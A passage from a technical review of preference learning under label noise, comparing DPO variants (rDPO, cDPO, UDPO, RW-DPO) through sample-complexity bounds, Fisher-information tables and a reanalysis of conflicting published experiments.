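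The lower bound is the loose one because its proof overstates how much information many labels provide together. Suppose we want to know whether a response wins 50 or 60 percent of its comparisons. Flips at ε = 0.2 turn these rates into 50 and 56 percent, shrinking the gap by a factor of 0.6. The evidence from independent labels grows with the square of this gap, but the proof adds up the gaps themselves, as if n labels separated the two cases n times as well as one. Telling the two cases apart with 5 percent error either way takes about 270 clean labels or 750 noisy ones, 2.8 times as many.

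The same holds in general. The total Kullback–Leibler divergence over independent labels is the sum of the divergences for each label. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) gives a formula for the largest fraction of this divergence that can remain after a noisy channel with two inputs. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, at most (1−2ε)² of the clean value remains.

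Lower bounds with the squared factor also exist for whole learning problems. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows that a classifier of complexity d needs at least on the order of d/((1−2ε)²e) examples, with labels flipped with probability ε, to reach error rate e. The bound holds for quantum learners and therefore also for ordinary ones.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove a lower bound for Bradley–Terry rewards specifically. In their setting annotators reverse their own answers at random, with a known probability, to keep their opinions private. This is one of the few cases in which a developer really does know ε. Leaving out constants, the squared error of any estimator is at least

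(d/n) · (1 + ε²/(1−2ε)²).

For the corrected loss, they prove an upper bound that grows as d/((1−2ε)²n). The two dependences on ε never differ by more than a factor of 5, and both grow without limit as ε approaches one half. Strong privacy therefore requires much more data. A privacy budget of 1, in the usual units, means a flip rate of 27 percent and 4.7 times as much data as noise-free labels would need, while a budget of 0.1 means 47.5 percent and 400 times as much.

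Chowdhury and colleagues also analyze prediction correction, but their guarantee for it requires every reward difference to stay below log((1−ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2. They impose this condition to keep the loss convex, but it probably needs to be stricter, since at that flip rate the loss is convex only for margins above −0.69.

The difference between the factors 1/(1−2ε) and 1/(1−2ε)² matters when buying labels. Suppose an expert charges five dollars per label and errs 5 percent of the time, and a crowd worker charges one dollar and errs 40 percent of the time. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* uses its lower bounds to derive a purchasing rule that ranks labels by (1−2ε) per dollar. This rule slightly favors the crowd worker, at 0.20 to the expert's 0.18. With the squared factor, the expert's labels provide about four times as much value per dollar, at 0.16 to the crowd worker's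 0.04.

### Clear pairs cost more

The factor 1/(1−2ε)² is a minimum, which only pairs of equally good responses attain. Fisher information shows how much the others cost. It measures how precisely one label determines an unknown quantity, here the log-odds z of a pair, and the standard error after n labels is about 1/√(n·I). A clean label has information

I = p(1−p).

For a recorded label, q changes with z at the rate (1−2ε)p(1−p), and the label has variance q(1−q), so

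Ĩ = (1−2ε)² p²(1−p)² / (q(1−q)).

Since q(1−q) = (1−2ε)²p(1−p) + ε(1−ε), the ratio of the two simplifies to

I/Ĩ = 1 + ε(1−ε) / [(1−2ε)² p(1−p)].

This is how many times more labels it takes to estimate the log-odds equally well:

| Clean probability p | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16 | 68 |
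| 0.99 | 15 | 46 | 134 | 607 |

When a preference is clear, its strength is measured by how rarely the worse response wins, and flipped labels obscure those rare wins. At p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the worse response wins 26 percent of recorded comparisons, with 18 percentage points coming from flips and only 8 from real wins.

The rDPO theorem doesn't capture this effect because it uses the same worst-case constant γ for clean and noisy data. The effect matters for the size of the rewards, which determines how far the policy moves. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of pairs with p = 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and a model might already have the reward differences right except for one common scale. Estimating that scale would then take 5.6 times as many noisy labels at ε = 0.2 as clean ones.

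Learning the order of a clear pair takes far fewer labels. With p = 0.9, a majority of three clean labels picks the better response 97 percent of the time. If 20 percent of labels are flipped, it takes eleven to reach 96 percent.

### Pairs that share a prompt or a response

All of these counts assume independent pairs, and preference datasets often break that assumption. In the movie-review experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, the six pairs for each prompt share four responses, so they contain at most three independent reward differences. The 10,000 training pairs could come from as few as 1,700 prompts.

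A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. If each prompt supplies m pairs whose contributions to the estimate have correlation ρ, n pairs are equivalent to n/(1 + (m−1)ρ) independent ones. With six pairs per prompt and a guessed correlation of 0.3, 10,000 clean pairs are equivalent to 4,000 independent ones.

Flips do less additional damage to such data than the table above suggests. With a linear reward and the corrected logistic loss, the labels matter only through an average that the correction divides by 1−2ε. When close pairs dominate, this multiplies each pair's own variance by 1/(1−2ε)² but leaves the covariance between pairs unchanged. At ε = 0.2, the variance grows from 1 + 1.5 to 2.8 + 1.5, a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. The data is still worth only about 2,300 independent clean pairs. Flips partly average out across related comparisons, but not if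 one annotator labels all six pairs and repeats the same mistake.

A labeling budget is usually better spent on new prompts than on more pairs from the same prompts. The exception is when a developer needs to estimate ε or check whether rewards add up, since both require repeated or overlapping comparisons.

### Why pair accuracy does not bound the policy's reward

Ordinary classification aims for low error on new examples, but a policy trained on preferences has to write responses, which may not appear in any training pair. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise. The accuracy that DPO optimizes measures how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Both probabilities can fall while the ratio of preferred to other rises, so this accuracy alone doesn't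 establish that the generated responses are better.

Take a prompt with three responses, where the reference policy gives a and b a probability of 0.495 each and gives c, which is gibberish, 0.01. Annotators compare only a and b, and a wins three times out of four. The two policies below fit those comparisons equally well:

| Policy | a | b | c | Odds of a against b | Divergence from the reference |
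|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| First trained policy | 0.7425 | 0.2475 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Second trained policy | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.99 | 3 | 4.5 |

DPO's loss depends only on the odds of a against b, so it is the same for both trained policies, with or without flipped labels and however many labels that pair has. The second policy writes gibberish 99 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model would reject this policy, because that method samples from the policy during training and would measure the divergence of 4.5 directly.

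Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this limitation is general. For DPO to reach the best policy, the reference policy must cover every response that any policy might give, meaning that the ratio π/π_ref stays below a fixed limit. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs this coverage only for policies close to the reference. Even for those policies the limit can be very large, so online training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their proofs use clean Bradley–Terry labels, so the problem exists even without label noise.

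In practice, a network generalizes from the pairs it has seen to other responses. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when the network moves that probability to better responses outside the dataset. They also propose a hybrid method that keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a divergence penalty measured on fresh samples. On a summarization task, the hybrid had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy.

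Even pair accuracy has an error floor that more flipped pairs don't lower. Wills and colleagues bound DPO's lowest achievable loss using triangle-curl, which measures how far the log-odds around a triangle of responses are from summing to zero. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and ε = 0.2, the log-odds after flipping sum to 0.15 away from zero. The excess loss is only about 0.0003, which by their inequality lowers accuracy on recorded labels by at most 2.4 points. The corrected loss removes the floor if ε is correct.

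### How separation changes the number of pairs

Im and Li study a simpler problem in which coverage can't fail. Every prompt has the same two one-token answers, and the prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferred answers. The model's internal representations of each group cluster around a direction, more or less tightly. They analyze training for a limited number of steps.

Their theorem describes a threshold. With N pairs and a concentration g, which is larger for tighter clusters, the error rate on clean pairs stays below a small value as long as

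ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2+g)/g) · √(log N / N).

Below the threshold, the bound on the error is proportional to e^(−dg²/(5(2+g))), where d is the number of features, and doesn't depend on ε. With 512 features, the exponential is negligible at g = 1 and 0.06 at g = ¼, but it is 0.47 at g = ⅛, where the bound is weak.

Solving for N shows that the number of pairs grows at least as fast as 1/(1−2ε)², the same factor as for rDPO. But concentration can affect the required number of pairs more than flips do. Reducing g from 1 to ⅛ multiplies it by about 32, ignoring the logarithm, while raising ε from 0 to 0.2 multiplies it by 2.8.

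In a test of the prediction, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on two datasets about model behavior, with up to half of the labels flipped. The distance between the average representations of the two groups was 18.3 for statements about willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the well-separated dataset held up to higher flip rates, while accuracy on the other began to fall almost linearly at much lower rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and was more robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model separated them less well and was less robust. A developer can measure this separation before training, but only with labels that are mostly right.

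Im and Li suggest that the theorem also covers flip rates that vary between pairs, with ε replaced by their average. That is plausible when the variation doesn't depend on a pair's content, but not when errors concentrate on one topic.

### How reward grows with the number of pairs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measure the reward of the final responses instead of the error on pairs. In their theory, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a policy may diverge from the reference by at most K. After M comparisons, no method can raise the average reward by more than

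s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2fM)}),

where f is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because picking the best of many random draws brings slowly diminishing returns. This upper limit is the same for noisy and noiseless labels. Noise lowers the gain that they can guarantee, but the loss vanishes in proportion as M and K grow.

The proof reaches this gain by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. With M = 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 responses with 773 labels each, so the noise in any one label hardly matters. Sharing responses between pairs helps here because the aim is to find the best response in a fixed set.

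The experiments used the opposite design. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward, and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its choices. Each of 1,000 prompts had 600 responses, split into 300 pairs. In the noisy version, labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless values.

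The disagreements come from ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness, so the flip rate ε is zero. A developer who mistook that figure for the flip rate and set ε = 0.336 would expect to need 9 times as much data.

The experiments used 600 to 300,000 training pairs and recorded the highest true reward each model could achieve by picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. The curve a + b√(log M) fitted well. For the smallest model, it explained 99.2 percent of the variation without noise and 95.1 percent with noise. A curve in log M fitted about equally well (99.0 and 95.4 percent), so the exact form is uncertain, but curves in √M and M fitted clearly worse. The fits describe each curve's shape, not its height, so they don't show how much the noise reduced the reward.

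If the form is right and a set of pairs with flips acts like a smaller set of clean ones, flips reduce reward less than one might expect from the table of extra data. At 300,000 pairs, a 20 percent flip rate would eliminate about 14 percent of the improvement gained by growing the dataset from 600 pairs, and a 40 percent flip rate would eliminate about 48 percent. This extrapolation assumes that the correction for flips works as well as the theory allows.

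The number of prompts also grows with the number of pairs, because Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs per prompt throughout. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so the rising curve may mostly reflect how many different prompts the reward model has seen. A dataset with one pair for each of 300,000 prompts could behave quite differently.

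## Testing whether a correction worked

Every loss in the earlier sections affects how far the policy moves from the reference as well as how flipped labels are treated. A higher win rate can therefore come from handling the flips better or just from moving the policy a better distance from the reference. Most published comparisons can't separate these two causes, but a developer can design a test that does.

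### A test that separates noise from step size

To test a correction, researchers can take the most reliable pairs available and reverse a known share of the training labels at random, for example 0, 20 and 40 percent. The held-out labels should stay unchanged and come from experts or several annotators, because errors there shrink every difference in accuracy.

A correction can be tested by training at each injected noise rate with several assumed rates ε̂, including zero (plain DPO) and at least one value above the injected rate. If the correction works for the reason the theory gives, the best ε̂ rises with the injected rate. If the same ε̂ is best at 0, 20 and 40 percent injected noise, it is probably acting as a second learning rate.

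Plain DPO needs as much tuning as the methods it is compared with. Flipped labels slow its training, so its best learning rate and stopping time at 40 percent flips may differ from those on the original labels. Testing three injected rates, five assumed rates and three learning rates takes 45 runs, and saved checkpoints make it possible to compare stopping times without more runs. Repeating the best DPO run and the best corrected run at each injected rate with two more seeds adds 12. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a two-epoch run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters took between 3.2 and 5.4 hours on one consumer graphics card, so 57 such runs would take about 180 to 310 hours.

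The seeds should change which labels flip and the data order. Resampling responses from the same trained policy measures only evaluation noise, which is itself large. If two policies each win about 80 percent of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.8 points. Detecting a true gap of 2 points at two standard errors takes about 3,200 prompts, and they should not be the prompts used to choose the settings.

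A logistic regression on the trusted pairs can test whether the model's probabilities are right, which win rates and accuracy can't. The regression predicts which response wins from the model's reward difference alone, with no intercept. A slope of 1 means the reward differences have the right size, and a slope below 1 means the correction made them too large. If 40 percent of the training labels were flipped, plain DPO should have a slope of about 5 on close pairs, because flips at that rate multiply small reward differences by 0.2. With 1,000 trusted pairs and reward differences that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope is about 0.08.

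### What "0 percent injected" means

Wang and colleagues point out that a manual flip rate of zero does not mean clean data. If a dataset already has a random flip rate ε₀ and a researcher flips a further share f, the total rate ε satisfies

1 − 2ε = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2f).

| Flips already present | 0% injected | 20% injected | 40% injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 42% |
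| 20% | 20% | 32% | 44% |

Experiments that give a method the "true" noise rate usually give it the injected rate, which is too low if the dataset already contained errors. The gap is small at 40 percent injected noise but large at zero, where the method assumes clean labels. Correcting the original errors can also legitimately improve results when no noise is injected, so a gain there may come from that or from a badly tuned baseline.

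Injected label flips usually affect every pair with the same probability, while annotators may err mostly on one topic or always in favor of long answers. Correcting injected flips therefore doesn't show that a method can correct the errors already in a dataset.

### Why rDPO gains nothing in one paper and 15 points in another

Two papers report conflicting results for rDPO, the backward-corrected loss, on Llama-3.2-3B models trained on the helpful-harmless data (HH-RLHF) with 40 percent of labels flipped. The table gives win rates.

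| Method | Nishimori and colleagues, 0% injected | 40% injected | Wang and colleagues, 0% injected | 40% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 69.8 |
| cDPO (smoothing) | 84.3 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 70.9 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| ROPO, loss only | 86.3 | 81.2 | | |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | 85.8 | 82.1 | | |
| IPO | | | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| Dr. DPO | | | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| UDPO | | | 90.8 | 85.6 |

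The gain from rDPO at 40 percent is 0.1 points on the left and 14.6 on the right. Both groups first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, then used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000005. Much else differed:

| | Nishimori and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Training data | 20,000 pairs sampled from HH-RLHF | The "helpful-base" part of HH-RLHF |
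| Epochs | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs per step | 32 | 128 |
| Rate given to rDPO | The injected rate | Chosen from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
| Compared with | A reference response | The model before preference training |

DPO lost 4.9 points in the first experiment as the flip rate rose from 0 to 40 percent, compared with 15.6 in the second, so a correction had less damage to repair in the first.

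Training length is the most likely reason. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, rDPO's constant extra push raises the slope on each pair from DPO's ½ to

½ + ε/(1 − 2ε) = 1 / (2(1 − 2ε)),

so the whole gradient is DPO's gradient multiplied by a constant, 5 at ε = 0.4. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels a constant factor. The two methods only part once the margins have grown. At a margin of 0.5, DPO gives a flipped label 65 percent more pull than a correct one, and rDPO only 10 percent more. In a short run that keeps its margins small, rDPO is nearly the same algorithm as DPO.

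*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared DPO and rDPO after one and two epochs of training, with the same model, data and judge. At 10, 20 and 30 percent flipped labels, rDPO's lead over DPO was 0.5, 0.0 and 0.4 points after one epoch, and 3.5, 4.9 and 5.5 points after two. This fits both sides of the disagreement, although a gain of 5 points is far from 15.

Another possible explanation is that Nishimori and colleagues may have run label smoothing instead of rDPO. The appendix to their preprint prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign between its two terms where the definition has a minus, which makes the formula a constant multiple of the label-smoothing loss. A proof in the same appendix has the correct minus. The printed formula is weak evidence about what they ran, because the cDPO formula next to it also contains an error. Its two weights are swapped, so with no flips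 it would train the policy to prefer every recorded loser, and such a policy is unlikely to have scored 84.3.

The scores slightly favor the minus sign. With a plus sign and an optimizer like Adam, rDPO should have matched cDPO, but on UltraFeedback it scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher at every positive flip rate and stayed within 0.4 points of DPO. These gaps are no larger than the standard deviation between repeated samplings, so anyone reusing the result should check the sign in the released code.

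A wrong sign would not account for the whole difference, because other methods show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend a setting of their normalized UDPO loss that corresponds to an assumed flip rate of 44 percent, where the slope of the loss has the same shape as that of the sigmoid loss to within 25 percent. Although the two losses are nearly the same, normalized UDPO beat DPO by 15.9 points at 40 percent flips, while the sigmoid loss in the other paper beat DPO by 2.5.

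Tuning the assumed rate probably explains little. Both groups could set it to 0.4 when 40 percent of the labels were flipped. If the three candidate rates were equally good and the choice depended on the same 1,000 test prompts, picking the best would add about one point by chance. It matters more that Wang and colleagues list no tuning grid for plain DPO.

The starting model may contribute. Im and Li found that an instruction-tuned model was more robust to flipped labels than the base version, which is consistent with the smaller damage to DPO in the first experiment. The data also differ. The full HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the judge scored only helpfulness, so some of the clean labels favor responses that the judge would score lower.

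A weak judge would also hide differences. If a judge picks the wrong response at random with probability e, it multiplies every gap in win rate by 1 − 2e, just as flips do to gaps in accuracy. A judge that errs 20 percent of the time would reduce a gap of 14.6 points to 8.8. To reduce it to 0.1, the judge would have to guess on almost every comparison, yet GPT-4o-mini's judgments still showed the damage that flips did to DPO. GPT-5's judgments were compared with those of three human annotators on 100 prompts, using Qwen-3-1.7B at 40 percent flips. The annotators gave DPO a win rate of 62.6 and UDPO 67.6, while GPT-5 gave them 62.0 and 71.0. The humans agreed with GPT-5 on the direction, but with so few prompts a gap of 5 points is within chance.

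Training length is the only one of these differences that anyone has varied while holding the rest fixed. A decisive experiment would run both losses for one and three epochs from both starting models, with a tuned DPO baseline.

### Gains that the injected flips cannot explain

If a method helps by undoing injected flips, its lead over DPO should be small with no injected flips and grow as more are added. The table shows each method's lead in win-rate points. "Most flips" means a flip rate of 40 percent, or 30 percent in the last two rows.

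| Experiment | Method | Lead at 0% injected | Lead at most flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Sigmoid | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, HH-RLHF, Llama | rDPO | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, Reddit summaries, Llama | rDPO | 13.7 | 21.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Reddit summaries, Llama | IPO | 14.3 | 13.2 |
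| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, one epoch | RW-DPO | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, two epochs | RW-DPO | 2.8 | 20.6 |

On the Reddit summaries with no injected flips, DPO scored 72.2, while rDPO, IPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO all scored between 85.9 and 86.8. A bad DPO setup for this dataset is a simpler explanation than errors already in the data, because IPO has no correction for flips and did as well as the methods that do. Existing errors could in principle explain the gap if about 20 percent of the labels were already flipped. That estimate comes from extending DPO's trend up to rDPO's score, since DPO's score fell roughly in proportion to 1 − 2ε as flips were added. Reporting the DPO policy's divergence from the reference would show whether it had moved too far or not far enough, which the win rates don't show.

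On HH-RLHF, IPO's win rate rose from 85.6 to 89.3 percent when 20 percent of the labels were flipped. Random flips have the same effect on IPO as a larger β, so if the rise is real, IPO had been moving too far from the reference policy on the original labels. The rise is about 2.5 standard errors, without allowing for randomness in training.

The assumed rate also fails the test described above. In the tuning experiments on HH-RLHF, normalized UDPO did best with a high assumed rate whether 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels had been flipped. Wang and colleagues see this as support for their claim that overestimating the rate does no harm. We would also see this result if the assumed rate mainly set the shape of the loss.

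Their reward models give better evidence that prediction correction deals with noise. They scored each reward model by letting it pick the best of 20 responses from the model before preference training, a test that depends only on how the reward model orders responses. Averaged over two datasets and three flip rates, the results were:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, plain loss | 75.5 | 63.9 |
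| Reward model, backward correction | 75.7 | 65.9 |
| Reward model, prediction correction (URM) | 79.4 | 70.1 |
| Policy, DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| Policy, rDPO | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| Policy, UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 |

Backward correction improved policies by 9 to 13 points and reward models by 0 to 2. We would expect this if it mostly changes the size of the rewards, which matters for a policy but not for picking the best of 20 responses. Prediction correction improved reward models by 4 to 6 points, so it must also have improved how they rank responses. This fits the theory, because prediction correction's bounded loss slows the memorization of flipped labels over three epochs, while backward correction does not. The advantage carried over to reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the policy trained with 40 percent of labels flipped reached a win rate of 56.5 percent with the corrected reward model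 and 48.5 percent with the plain one.

Prediction correction also helped when the chance of a label flip depended on the pair. In a test with Qwen-3-1.7B, the flip rate averaged 40 percent, with flips concentrated on pairs with similar scores. DPO won 56.4 percent of comparisons, rDPO 63.7 percent and UDPO 68.0 percent. The paper has no run-to-run standard deviations for these tables.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proposes RW-DPO, which lowers a label's weight when the policy contradicts it. The table adds RW-DPO and rDPO to the earlier UltraFeedback results, with 30 percent of labels flipped and after two epochs.

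| Method | Accuracy on clean test pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 66.9 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | 64.3 | 40.0 |
| RW-DPO | 61.2 | 55.1 |

The two measures rank the four methods in opposite orders. A method that only undid the injected flips could at best match DPO on the original labels, which scores 50. RW-DPO's score of 55.1 has a standard deviation of 2.9, but its average over the three positive flip rates is 54.1, so part of its gain probably comes from something other than undoing the flips. Possible sources are existing errors in UltraFeedback and an untuned β of 0.01.

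When we know which labels were flipped, we can also check which ones a method down-weights. RW-DPO down-weighted about 31 percent of the flipped labels. Of all the labels it down-weighted, 24 to 50 percent were flipped, compared with the 10 to 30 percent expected from picking labels at random. At least half of the labels it down-weighted were therefore correct.

### Simulations with known rewards

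The earlier results from the linear simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* were averages over four flip rates. The table gives the relative distance between the fitted and true weights at each rate, including zero. The oracle is a logistic fit to the clean labels, and the flip likelihood is the prediction-corrected loss.

| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
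| Oracle | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| cDPO | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

Both corrections help a lot when some labels are flipped, and both do harm when none are. rDPO has a larger error on clean labels than at 30 percent flips because it inflates rewards that were already the right size. Tuning on clean validation pairs should have prevented this harm, because both losses become the plain logistic loss at an assumed flip rate of zero, so a search that included zero could have picked DPO's result of 0.162. The paper attributes the harm to assuming a positive flip rate. A developer can avoid most of it by always including ε̂ = 0 in the search.

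The simulation also included a version in which the chance of a flip depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features had skewed distributions. In that version, correcting for a single average flip rate barely improved the direction of the fitted weights. At 20 percent flips, the angle between the fitted and true weights was 0.42 radians for DPO, 0.43 for rDPO and 0.39 for the flip likelihood, against 0.15 for the oracle. At 40 percent, every method was off by about a radian.

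These results need checking before they are applied to language models. When the simulated flips affected only clear pairs, RW-DPO found 95 percent of them, and 91 percent of the labels it flagged were flipped. On UltraFeedback, where the flips were random and the model's margins were less informative, it found 31 percent of the flips.

### Classical corrections on single responses

Pan and colleagues ran the widest comparison of classical methods on reward data, but their labels are for single responses, not pairs. They took ratings from three datasets and turned each into a yes-or-no label for whether it was above the dataset's mean. They then flipped some training labels and trained a small network on fixed representations from an existing reward model. The table shows some of their results, where lower is better.

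| Method | HelpSteer, squared error | UltraFeedback, squared error | PKU-SafeRLHF, squared error | PKU-SafeRLHF, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.273 |
| Prediction correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| HOC | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.253 |
| CSGN | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 | 0.190 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0.074 |

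Prediction correction lowered the squared error by only 3 to 7 percent. The methods that did best, such as CSGN and ILDE, allow the error rate to vary between responses. SelectiveRM, the paper's own method, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the labels that fit worst. It works best when the share of labels it keeps is about one minus the noise rate, so it also needs an estimate of that rate.

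The last two columns rank some methods differently. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HOC has a lower squared error than prediction correction but more than twice the absolute error. Expected squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, while absolute error, like the sigmoid loss, pushes predictions toward 0 or 1. Squared error is therefore the better measure for a developer who cares about the strength of preferences.

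It is unclear how much of this holds for pairs, because the label of a pair depends on both responses. Pan and colleagues also treat the original labels as clean because Cleanlab flagged at most 6 percent of them. Better reward models led to modest gains in the final policies. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM cut the squared error by 36 percent. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the SelectiveRM reward model, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.
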